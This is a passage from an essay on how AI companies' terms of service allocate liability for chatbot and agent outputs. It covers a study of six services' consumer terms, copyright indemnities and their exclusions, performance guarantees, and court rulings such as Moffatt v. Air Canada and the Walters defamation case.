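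Anthropic's American consumer terms have no arbitration clause and no ban on class actions, but users must sue in San Francisco and waive claims under the laws of other places. If a user breaks the rules on using Claude, Anthropic can ask a court to stop them, and the user agrees not to demand proof that Anthropic suffered actual damage. The terms don't similarly relax what users must prove when they sue over a harmful output.

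### A study of six services

These clauses are close to standard across the industry. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat. It used 21 documents archived in November 2025 and took the position of a user in the European Union.

Four researchers reviewed the six services in pairs, with a different pair for each service. The two researchers in each pair answered the same 59 questions separately and then compared their answers. The pairs disagreed in 86 cases, which they resolved with help from one of the four, who had experience with legal terms. In 57 of these cases, only one researcher had recorded an answer. There were 24 disagreements about Copilot and two about Le Chat. If researchers with a questionnaire can miss what a contract contains, someone who just clicks "accept"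 is unlikely to find it.

This study found, as mentioned earlier, that users are liable for outputs under every set of terms. None of the six companies accepted that liability or told users how to control the outputs. None promised accuracy or described the quality of service a subscription buys.

The company controls almost everything that shapes an output except what the user types. It chooses the training data and adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally cannot see. When an output breaks the rules, users can only change their inputs "and hope for the best", as Pandit and colleagues put it, and the company can suspend or close their accounts over it. The researchers cite Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After people used it to produce sexual abuse images of children, X repeated that users alone were responsible. Someone who asks for such an image is plainly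 to blame, but that does not explain why the company that built and ran the system should bear no responsibility.

Unusually, Mistral's terms bar customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires the report. Pandit and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act places this duty to report on businesses, but Mistral's terms don't distinguish businesses from individual consumers. A consumer who took the clause at face value might not report an injury that regulators would want to know about.

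The study covers what companies wrote, and a court may not enforce all of it. Five of the six accepted that the consumer's local law applies, while DeepSeek recognised only Chinese law. A provider that makes users liable for outputs may also still be liable for some claims itself. In its British terms, which the researchers did not examine, Anthropic makes users responsible for their inputs and for Claude's actions but accepts unlimited liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence. It also accepts responsibility for other foreseeable losses, up to the greater of £100 or six months' payments.

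Pandit and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 providers by Edwards and colleagues, which found that providers assigned the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content to users. Edwards and colleagues doubted that competition would improve these terms, and the later results support them, at least for consumers. Few people read the terms before choosing a chatbot, so a company that accepted more of the risk would take on a cost and win few customers.

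### When the output is an action

A user who gets a written answer has a chance to prevent the harm. The shopper can read the cleaning advice, notice the warning on the bottle and decide not to use the products. An agent may act before anyone reads its output, so a user with a duty to check that output may only be able to do so after the damage is done.

OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 make users responsible for supervising dots, its personal agents. Users must give clear instructions, set suitable limits, and review what the agent does and writes, more carefully when the stakes are higher. They must also monitor their accounts and promptly report any payment errors to the bank or payment provider. The terms for dots do not mention a refund from OpenAI.

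Suppose a subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year asks a dot to book a flight to Birmingham, England, and it buys $3,000 of non-refundable tickets to Birmingham, Alabama. The subscriber is responsible for the purchase. Even if they could prove that OpenAI was at fault, the cap would limit recovery to $240, or 8% of the loss. The bank may not help either, because the subscriber gave the agent permission to use the card.

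OpenAI has a reasonable case for making users bear some of these losses. The user decides whether to give the agent a card and can set a spending limit with almost no effort. If they don't set one and the agent spends too much, they neglected that precaution. The case is weaker if the instruction was clear and the model misread it. The user could have caught the error by approving every purchase, but an agent that needs such close supervision is much less useful.

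Under Anthropic's terms, consumers are likewise responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, and they agree that its actions may not work as they intended.

### Do users already have both the benefit and the risk?

The companies' best defence of these terms is that they already assign the gains and losses from an output to the same person. The customer owns the output, decides how to use it and keeps whatever it earns. If a $20 subscription helps someone write a novel that sells a million copies, OpenAI gets none of the royalties. It seems fair that the customer should also bear the loss when an output turns out badly.

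The customer also usually knows better than the provider how much damage a bad output could do. Suppose 1,000 businesses each pay $60,000 a year, and ten of them lose $2 million each. If the provider had to cover the $20 million, it would need another $20,000 from every customer, including those who use the model for harmless work. Leaving the risk with customers lets those with the most to lose buy insurance or test more carefully. Anthropic tells American consumers that it would not offer the service without its limits on liability. That is hard to accept in full, because it offers the service in Britain with weaker limits.

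The defence is stronger when the customer can assess the risk. A large business can test a model on thousands of its own questions before using it, and may be able to negotiate better terms. A consumer sees one answer at a time. Owning the output doesn't let them inspect the model or learn how often it gets chemistry wrong, so they cannot judge whether $20 a month is a good price for the service and its risks together.

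The defence does not work for third parties. The neighbour in the laundry room received no output and agreed to no terms. It may be fair for the retailer to bear the cost instead of the provider, since the retailer earned far more from the sale. But if the retailer is bankrupt and the provider is not liable in tort, the neighbour bears the cost of an output that benefited both of them.

The customer also doesn't get quite the whole benefit, because providers can train on consumers' conversations. Pandit and colleagues recommend that a provider that uses this data also be liable for it. One conversation is worth too little to justify much liability, but the recommendation applies the companies' own principle to them.

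The principle would cost AI companies more if they took a share of what customers earn. In the earlier example, OpenAI received a 2% royalty, or $20 million a year, on a drug that caused $300 million of injuries. If a company that receives 2% of the benefit should bear 2% of the harm, OpenAI should pay $6 million. Its standard business cap would allow more than that, because the $20 million in royalties would count as money the customer had paid over the past year. But the cap only limits what OpenAI could owe, and the manufacturer would still have to overcome the disclaimer and the exclusion of indirect losses. If injured patients sued OpenAI directly over the model's output, the standard indemnity would require the manufacturer to cover the cost. Unless the parties negotiated different terms, OpenAI could keep the $20 million and pay nothing.

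## Which harms do AI companies already agree to pay for?

The standard contracts make one large exception for intellectual property. Providers usually promise that if a copyright holder sues a paying business customer over a model's output, they will take over the defense and pay what the court awards. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all make some version of this promise. The drug manufacturer in the last example would have to compensate injured patients itself, but if the model had copied a publisher's text into the patient leaflet, OpenAI might have to pay the publisher.

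### How the promise spread

When generative AI tools first went on sale, most providers disclaimed all responsibility for outputs, according to the law firm Proskauer. Microsoft broke with this practice on 7 September 2023. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, its president, Smith, and chief legal officer, Nowbar, promised that the company would defend business customers sued over the output of its Copilot assistants and pay any judgment or settlement. They wrote that because Microsoft charged for Copilot, any legal issues its use created should be "our problem rather than our customers' problem". In November, Microsoft extended the promise to businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and renamed it the Customer Copyright Commitment.

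Its competitors followed within 15 weeks. Google Cloud promised to cover claims about both its training data and generated output. Sam Altman announced OpenAI's version, Copyright Shield, at a developer conference, and Anthropic announced its own on 19 December.

The promise covers paying business customers. Microsoft (2023) excluded free and consumer products. OpenAI covers output from its API (the service through which developers use its models) and from ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, but its clause doesn't mention the ChatGPT Business plan. Google's clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, excludes use paid for with free credits.

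### A claim that succeeds and a claim that fails

Suppose the hardware retailer pays Anthropic $20,000 a year and publishes a mould-removal guide written by Claude. A publisher sues, saying the guide copies passages from two of its home-repair handbooks.

Anthropic covers third-party claims that a customer's paid and authorised use of the service, or the resulting output, violates an intellectual property right. The publisher's claim qualifies. An objection by the publisher to Anthropic's training Claude on the handbooks would also qualify, because the promise covers training data.

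The retailer must tell Anthropic about the claim promptly and cooperate. If its failure to do so materially harms the defence, Anthropic owes it nothing. Anthropic chooses the lawyers, runs the case and negotiates any settlement. The retailer can reject a settlement only if the terms would require it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation, such as a ban on publishing repair guides.

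Suppose the publisher wins $30,000 for each handbook, the usual American maximum for statutory damages when the infringement was not wilful. A copyright owner can claim these damages without proving a loss. Anthropic pays the $60,000 and the legal costs, even though the $60,000 is three times the retailer's annual fees, because the liability cap does not apply to indemnities. The retailer still bears its own losses, such as the cost of reprinting the guide.

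Now suppose an employee had pasted a chapter of one handbook into Claude and asked for a shorter version. Anthropic doesn't cover claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's inputs, so the retailer itself pays for the claim over that handbook. If the publisher also sues Anthropic, the retailer has to defend Anthropic and pay that judgment too, because customers indemnify Anthropic against claims about their inputs.

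### The exclusions

The table compares the main exclusions in Anthropic's commercial terms, OpenAI's November 2026 service terms and Microsoft's Product Terms. Microsoft's conditions apply in addition to any in the customer's own licence agreement.

| Circumstance | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer disabled the safety filters | Not listed | No cover | No cover |
| Customer modified the output | No cover for claims arising from the change | No cover | No cover if the customer should know the change is likely to infringe |
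| Customer combined the output with other products | No cover for claims arising from the combination | No cover | Not listed |
| Customer's inputs | No cover for claims arising from them | No cover if the customer had no right to use them | No cover if the customer lacked sufficient rights to them |
| Customer should have known the use would infringe | No cover | No cover | No cover |
| Customer used the output as a trademark | No cover | No cover | No cover |
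| Customer used a patented invention in the output | No cover | Not listed | Not listed |
| Beta features | Not listed | No cover | Not listed |

The exclusion for combinations could remove most of the protection. The retailer's shopping assistant combines a model with the retailer's own website, and nearly every product built on an API involves a similar combination. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that the combination caused it. OpenAI's wording has no such limit, so on a literal reading the retailer loses its protection even if the combination had nothing to do with the copying. A court might well reject that reading, since it would leave the API customers the promise is meant for with almost no protection.

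The exclusion for modified outputs could let OpenAI refuse the claim if an editor has corrected the mould guide. Yet providers tell customers to review outputs before using them, and heavy rewriting may give the retailer its own copyright.

Excluding trademark claims is easier to justify. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a customer who asks Copilot for an original logo and gets one that resembles an existing trademark. Microsoft would not cover a trademark claim over that logo. The customer decides which logo to put on its products and can search the trademark register first.

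New features often have no cover. OpenAI excludes everything it labels as beta, and Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from text descriptions. Google Cloud (2026) published a list of protected services in April that includes its Gemini, Imagen and Veo models only in their generally available versions. Customers who try a feature early therefore bear the copyright risk while the provider learns how the feature behaves.

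### An indemnity that enforces safety settings

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* also sets rules for businesses that build on Azure OpenAI. They must give the model a metaprompt, or standing instruction, to avoid copyright infringement. They must test their product for reproduced material, deal with any significant copying and keep a report of the results.

Further requirements depend on what the product does. A writing assistant must run a filter that blocks known protected text and another that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A coding assistant can block protected code or label it, but if it only labels the code, the customer must comply with the licence cited. Some businesses save time by running the filter after the user has received the output, but Microsoft doesn't cover any protected text the filter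 flags at that point.

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove that it met all the requirements for its product. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), Microsoft sets separate requirements for other covered products with configurable safety controls, and customers must meet them even if they never changed the default settings. Microsoft keeps the requirements on a separate web page and generally allows six months to adopt a new safeguard, so a product that qualified at launch can lose its cover later even if the customer changes nothing. SAMexpert also found that output from an external model in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, is covered only if the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards.

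Smith and Nowbar gave this incentive as one of their reasons for the commitment. It benefits authors, who have no contract with Microsoft, because customers who want the protection have to leave the filters on. But a small business may not know it needed a test report until someone sues.

### Why copyright and not injury?

Microsoft's 2023 announcement expressly excluded defamation and other claims unrelated to intellectual property. Its Product Terms go further: the customer must indemnify Microsoft, with no cap, against claims arising from high-risk use, even claims that Microsoft was negligent. The terms define high-risk use as any use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage.

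A shopping assistant that recommends cleaning products might well count as high-risk. If Microsoft had supplied the model in the laundry-room case, it would defend the retailer against a claim that the answer copied a handbook. But if the neighbour sued Microsoft over the chlorine gas and won, the retailer would have to pay Microsoft's $100,000 bill. Microsoft can say the clause warns customers to add their own safeguards wherever a failure could hurt somebody. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain why the customer should also pay for Microsoft's negligence.

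Customer demand is part of the reason for the difference. Smith and Nowbar wrote that customers were worried about infringement claims, and how quickly competitors followed suggests that providers were competing for the same buyers. Proskauer described contract terms as a "key differentiator" between AI tools. Demand also helps explain why consumers, who rarely read the terms, got nothing. But a retailer would presumably like cover for injuries too, and the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't offer it.

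The provider's control over training data is a better reason in principle. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, points out that users have no feasible way to tell with confidence whether an output infringes. Making them pay can't teach them to avoid copying they can't detect. But the provider also chose the data the model learned chemistry from, and the retailer can't inspect that data either.

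Injuries often depend more on what the deployer and the user do, as a provider could point out. But copying depends on their actions too, and indemnities for it already exclude copying that the customer caused. An indemnity for injuries could likewise exclude cases where the retailer's instructions caused the bad advice or where the retailer had switched off a filter for dangerous chemicals.

Individual copyright losses are also easier to estimate than injury losses. American statutory damages cannot exceed $150,000 per work even for wilful infringement, although an owner can choose to claim actual losses and the infringer's profits instead. Lifetime care for one badly injured person can cost millions. Providers can reduce copying by comparing outputs with known texts, but nobody has a complete list of dangerous falsehoods to check them against. However, if a court ruled that a popular model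 infringed copyright because of how the provider trained it, thousands of customers might need defending at once, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not capped their promise to defend them. The cost of an injury indemnity with a fixed annual limit would be more predictable.

Providers also had their own copyright suits to fight. Microsoft had faced a class action over its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, since 2022, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2023). Smith and Nowbar described the commitment as extending Microsoft's roughly two decades of defending customers against patent claims. Defending a customer probably costs less when the provider is already paying lawyers to argue the same points about the same model. Controlling the defence also lets the provider stop a poorly funded customer from losing a case that sets a bad precedent for the whole industry.

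This last reason is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI companies also face suits over injuries, including those over ChatGPT's medical advice and the alleged murder plot. OpenAI's output indemnity still covers only intellectual property. Demand and existing lawsuits explain why the promise appeared when it did, but they don't justify limiting it to copyright. Microsoft's argument that a company should deal with the legal problems of a product it charges for doesn't justify that limit either, because it applies equally to a poisoned neighbour and a copied handbook.

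It is unclear how much the promise has cost the companies. Their terms and announcements include no figures for claims made, refused or paid, and parties often keep settlements confidential. Copyright owners may also prefer to sue the provider directly, as The New York Times did with Microsoft, because the provider has more money than most of its customers. If most owners do this, the indemnity costs providers little. Without published figures, customers can't tell whether claims are rare or whether the exclusions defeat most of them.

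### Counting copies in the training data

Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, proposes a much simpler rule, under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in its training data. Experts for each side could examine the data and testify about it. OpenAI's exclusions might instead require them to reconstruct what the customer typed, which other tools the customer used and who edited the result. Cohen considers those exclusions sensible but hard to apply.

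The proposal builds on a mathematical result about a "clean room". Imagine that a user works with a model whose training data did not include a particular copyrighted work or anything derived from it. Any resemblance to that work must then come from the user or from chance. Let β be the user's maximum probability of copying in the clean room, and κ the maximum probability of copying with the real model. Cohen proves a limit on κ under two conditions. The provider must train the model with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single item can affect the result, and no more than one item in the data may derive from the same copyrighted work. Leaving out some small terms, the limit is:

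κ ≈ e^ε × N × β

Here N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draws on, and ε measures how much influence the training allows each item. With 200,000 works and an ε of 5, κ is about 30 million times β. A user who will accept a 10% risk of copying therefore needs a clean-room risk of about three in a billion. (Cohen's own example gives one in a million, which doesn't match the formula.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could get the clean-room risk down to between one in a million and one in a billion, so even keeping the risk of copying to 10% requires a very careful user.

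The guarantee fails when a work appears repeatedly, because limiting the influence of each copy doesn't limit their combined influence. Only the provider can remove the duplicates, so Cohen would make the provider pay for them.

Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a dataset this clean and large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, though a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of items might be feasible. Providers would therefore be liable for many works under this rule, especially famous ones that websites quote repeatedly. The rule is also less fair without differential privacy, because an ordinary model might memorise a work that appeared only once in its training data, and an innocent user would then have to pay for the copying.

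This test would be difficult to adapt to the laundry-room case. Experts can count the copies of a handbook, but a model can give dangerous advice that appears nowhere in its training data.

### Guarantees of performance

Some sellers promise money if their AI performs badly. Intercom, which charges 99 cents for each customer query its agent Fin resolves, has two such offers. Under one, the *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a new customer who isn't satisfied can get back up to $1 million. The customer must have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations and ask within 90 days of subscribing. The offer excludes start-up and promotional plans, and Intercom can withdraw it at any time.

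The refund covers only what the customer spent on Fin. A business that paid for 250 resolutions would get $247.50. It would get the full $1 million only if it had paid for more than a million resolutions in three months.

The second offer is more generous. Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* promises to pay $1 million to a customer in its success programme if Fin resolves less than 65% of queries, which Intercom says is the rate for human staff. To qualify, a business must be in North America or Europe, have more than 250,000 conversations a month, use Fin with Intercom's or Zendesk's software, and have taken no other Fin promotion. A customer with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month for Fin, so the $1 million equals roughly six months of fees.

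Neither offer compensates people hurt by an answer. Chlorine advice that satisfied the shopper at the time would even help Fin reach its 65% target. If Fin missed the target, the retailer would get the $1 million and could keep all of it. The copyright indemnity comes closer to compensating victims, because the provider pays the judgment, but only after an outsider has sued the customer and won.

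## When do courts and statutes refuse to enforce these disclaimers?

A court may refuse to enforce a disclaimer if the victim never agreed to it, or clicked past a notice too faint for the click to count as agreement. Courts can also strike out grossly unfair terms, and some statutes forbid particular exclusions outright. Even without a disclaimer such as a $100 cap on damages, a victim with a $5,000 loss still has to prove that the company broke a promise or was at fault.

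### Victims who have an account

The neighbour in the laundry room did not agree to any terms, so under the privity rule no disclaimer or cap limits their claim. That protection is less secure for victims who are also the company's customers.

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images of her generated by its chatbot, Grok. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI countersued almost immediately, relying on a term that sends disputes to Texas. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports that xAI argued St. Clair had accepted its terms by asking Grok to delete the images. It also reports that xAI had updated those terms the day after she gave notice that she intended to sue. In June 2026 a federal court in New York enforced the Texas clause. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* notes that St. Clair had conceded that she had seen the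 terms.

That ruling decided where St. Clair could sue and did not limit what she could recover. But if the neighbour has a free ChatGPT account for homework help and the retailer's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI could try to apply its $100 cap to the chlorine claim. The neighbour could reply, with good reason, that the injury had nothing to do with their own use of ChatGPT.

Companies also have trouble relying on a contract they are not party to. Microsoft tried and failed to use OpenAI's terms to send ChatGPT subscribers' competition claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, although the judge dismissed their antitrust claim.

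A provider can also use its terms to sue a user. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok in breach of its terms. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over output from the company's own system. Winning damages from the user would not free xAI from claims by victims, who are not parties to the contract.

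### Did the user accept the terms?

In 2026 two federal judges in California refused to hold Grok users to its terms because of the website's design. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a user alleged that Grok had disclosed private information, and the company asked to move the case to Texas. The sign-up page had a black background and four sign-up buttons, followed by the line "Already have an account? Sign in". The notice about the terms was at the very bottom, in grey, with the links in white. The judge reasoned that a new user who reached the line about existing accounts would stop reading there. She also rejected the chat screen's notice, which was separated from the query box by empty space.

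In October another judge followed the same reasoning in *Rose v. SpaceXAI* and refused to send customers' complaints about automatic renewals to arbitration. Both cases concerned where to hear a dispute, but the inadequate notice was for the whole contract. If a user never accepted the terms, the disclaimer and the cap should be unenforceable along with the arbitration clause.

Other courts have been more lenient toward companies. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a New York court held a user without a lawyer to revised terms, partly because he had clicked "Got it" on a pop-up announcing them. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, doubts that "Got it" means "I accept" and thinks a competent lawyer might have won that argument.

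Large sums can depend on these details. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* discusses a proposed class action against OpenAI in which the plaintiff estimates that the class has millions of members and each violation carries $5,000 in statutory damages. One million violations would come to $5 billion. OpenAI's terms include a class-action waiver, but the company presents them in a line at the bottom of the ChatGPT homepage that begins "By messaging ChatGPT", much like the wording that failed for Grok. A court could still distinguish the two cases based on layout, colour and how each user signed up.

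Users who did accept the terms can sometimes challenge the arbitration clause itself. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one in a rent-payment service's terms because the company could change the terms at any time without notice. The court treated the company's promise to arbitrate as illusory, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*. OpenAI's clause looks safer because the company promises notice of such changes. A clause may also not cover the user's claim. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that a minor's case against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, returned to court after an arbitrator found that the clause did not cover the claims.

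The defective-notice argument gives consumers weak protection, because the company can fix the notice by adding a checkbox. After that, nearly every new user will have accepted the cap, whether or not they read it.

### Unconscionability and public policy

American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable. California law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's American consumer terms, requires both unfairness in how the contract was made, such as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a harsh or one-sided result. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

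OpenAI's $100 liability cap is open to challenge because consumers can't negotiate it and it protects only the company. But a free user has paid nothing and can switch to a competitor, and California courts have been fairly tolerant of such terms when the loss is small. In 2015, a state appeals court enforced a similar exclusion against a YouTube user whose videos had lost their comments and view counts. A court might be less willing to enforce the cap against a user with a $40,000 hospital bill.

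Courts can also strike down a release from liability because it harms the public. The leading case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, from 1963. Hugo Tunkl had to sign away claims for negligence to enter a university hospital, and later sued over his treatment there. The Supreme Court of California held the release invalid and listed six features of transactions in which such releases tend to fail:

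- the business is of a kind generally thought suitable for public regulation
- the service is important to the public and often a practical necessity
- the business offers it to anyone who qualifies
- the business has much greater bargaining power
- it uses a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence
- the customer's person or property comes under its control.

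A transaction need not have all six *Tunkl* factors. ChatGPT plainly has the third and the fifth, since almost anyone can sign up and OpenAI's standard terms give consumers no option to pay extra for protection against negligence. OpenAI also has more bargaining power than its consumers. Control is the weakest match, because Tunkl was a patient under the hospital's control, whereas someone reading medical advice on a phone can close the app and call a doctor. An agent with access to the user's bank account has more control, so *Tunkl* may fit agents better than chatbots. Necessity depends on the use, and California courts have usually enforced releases for optional activities such as skiing and gym membership.

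Whatever the service, California law does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's highest court held that this rule covers caps on liability as well as complete exclusions. A company also cannot obtain an advance release from liability for gross negligence. Most harmful outputs will involve none of these, because the usual complaint is ordinary negligence.

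### Physical injury and American sales law

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute, for sales of goods. Under section 2-719(3), a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is "prima facie unconscionable", so the seller has to persuade the court that the limit is fair. This presumption does not apply to commercial losses.

Suppose a company sells a talking toy that runs on a language model, with terms in the box that cap damages at $100. The toy tells a child that button batteries are sweets, and the hospital bill is $40,000. The cap is presumptively unenforceable because the toy is a consumer good. If ChatGPT gives the same answer on a parent's phone, the rule is harder to apply because the Code defines goods as movable things. Courts have often applied the Code to software sold on disc and sometimes to downloads,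 but they have more difficulty with online services, where the customer never receives a copy of the program. For mixed sales, they traditionally ask whether the goods or the service predominated, and ChatGPT is nearly all service. A judge could still borrow the rule by analogy when deciding whether the cap is unconscionable.

Even if the Code applies, section 2-719 governs remedies for a broken promise about quality, and OpenAI makes no such promise about outputs. In most states, clear "as is" wording removes the implied promises, so the family would have no contract claim for the rule to protect. They would have to sue in tort, and the court would apply the tests described above to the cap.

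### European and British rules

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for a consumer's death or injury.

The EU's Court of Justice tests good faith by asking whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably expect the consumer to have agreed to the term in an individual negotiation. If OpenAI's American cap, converted to €100, were in a contract with a student in Dublin, the student might well agree to it for a free service that loses an essay. Hardly anyone would agree to it for a poisoning, so the cap probably fails for injuries. A €5,000 loss from bad tax advice falls between these cases, and the student could point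 out that the same contract makes users responsible for every output.

If the cap is unfair, it doesn't bind the student, and the court cannot replace it with a higher one. A company that sets the cap at €100 therefore risks having no cap at all, which gives it a reason to choose a moderate figure.

Pandit and colleagues apply the directive to the six chatbot services they studied. They argue that the terms fail the good-faith requirement partly because consumers can't understand them or meet the duties they impose. They also match clauses to the directive's annex, including clauses that let a company change its service without notice. They call DeepSeek's choice of Chinese law unfair outright, but mostly describe other terms as "potentially unfair". That caution is appropriate because the study relies on the documents and cites no court ruling on an AI company's terms.

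Companies often state that their liability limits apply only as far as the law permits, as in the version of OpenAI's European terms recorded by ConductAtlas. Pandit and colleagues object that a consumer can't be expected to know what the law permits. The phrase helps the company in court, and it may also discourage people with valid claims from making them.

In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding or restricting its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence. If a chatbot's cleaning advice injures a user and costs them £20,000, a £100 cap does not limit what they can recover, provided they can prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. This is why Anthropic's British terms do not cap liability for such injuries. Its cap on other losses must pass a fairness test like the European one.

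Where it applies, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 extends the ban to contracts between businesses, and it allows a business to exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. New EU product liability rules go further and forbid companies to contract out of them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The two best-known rulings on false statements by chatbots came out differently, mostly because of what the person reading the answer believed.

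After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told Moffatt they could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the correct rule, that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

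In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another and did not have to check them against each other. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

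The tribunal did not decide whether a company can disclaim what its chatbot tells customers, though people often cite the case as proof that it can't. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but that defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them. The decision also doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong. A prominent warning could have made Moffatt's reliance less reasonable, though an airline would struggle to explain why customers should doubt what it tells them about its own fares.

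### ChatGPT and the radio host

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT wrongly stated that he had been accused of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and was suspicious of the answer, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

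In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* gives three grounds for the ruling. The first is that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, because OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT makes mistakes. AEI, a think tank, adds that ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open his link and had no information from the period of the lawsuit.

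The second ground was that Walters could not show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would produce falsehoods. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable no matter how much care it took. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence against that. As a public figure, he also had to meet a higher standard of fault, which he could not do. The third ground was that he admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

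Walters never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and the court didn't treat him as if he had. It used the warnings as evidence of how a reader would understand the answer. A disclaimer can therefore weaken an outsider's claim without binding the outsider, at least in defamation, where the harm depends on what readers believe. This reasoning doesn't apply as neatly to the laundry room, where chlorine injures the neighbour whatever the shopper thought of the advice. However, a warning that the shopper ignored could shift some of the fault to the shopper.

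It is hard to tell how far the warnings would protect OpenAI in a stronger case. Suppose ChatGPT tells an employer that a job applicant was convicted of fraud, which it has invented, and the employer believes it and rejects the applicant. The employer saw the same warnings as Riehl but had no special reason for suspicion, and the applicant lost a job. If general warnings defeat the applicant's claim too, defamation law will offer very little protection against chatbots. The Georgia ruling doesn't settle the question, because Walters would have lost on damages even if OpenAI had never warned anyone.

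### When advertising contradicts the terms

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a factual claim or description that becomes part of the bargain is an express warranty, and a disclaimer that contradicts it has no effect. Vague praise, such as "brilliant advice" on a cleaning robot's box, creates no warranty. But if the seller prints "every answer checked against the manufacturers' safety data" on the box, an "as is" clause in the terms can't withdraw that promise. The seller may still argue that the written contract replaced all earlier statements, and the Code may not apply to an online service.

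Laws against deceptive advertising avoid that doubt because they cover services too. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, asks whether a claim would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A misleading headline can still be deceptive even if the small print is accurate. In 2024 the agency took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Such cases can stop false claims and return some of what customers paid, but they rarely compensate anyone for an injury.

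The EU connects advertising to the contract more directly. Its 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a service to perform as consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's public statements into account. A company can depart from that standard only if it tells the consumer about the specific shortcoming and the consumer separately accepts it, so a general "as is" clause is not enough. If the service falls short, the directive entitles consumers to have it corrected, get a lower price or end the contract, but it leaves compensation to national law.

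These rules matter most for products such as ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose terms disclaim diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI can argue that supporting a clinician is different from making the diagnosis. That argument is plausible if OpenAI makes the same distinction in its advertising, but much less so if it advertises better diagnoses.

### Legal and medical advice

In October 2025 OpenAI revised its rules to forbid using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Bloomberg Government found that the revision was mostly a change of wording, although some lawyers had celebrated it as the end of legal advice from ChatGPT. ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and OpenAI said the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

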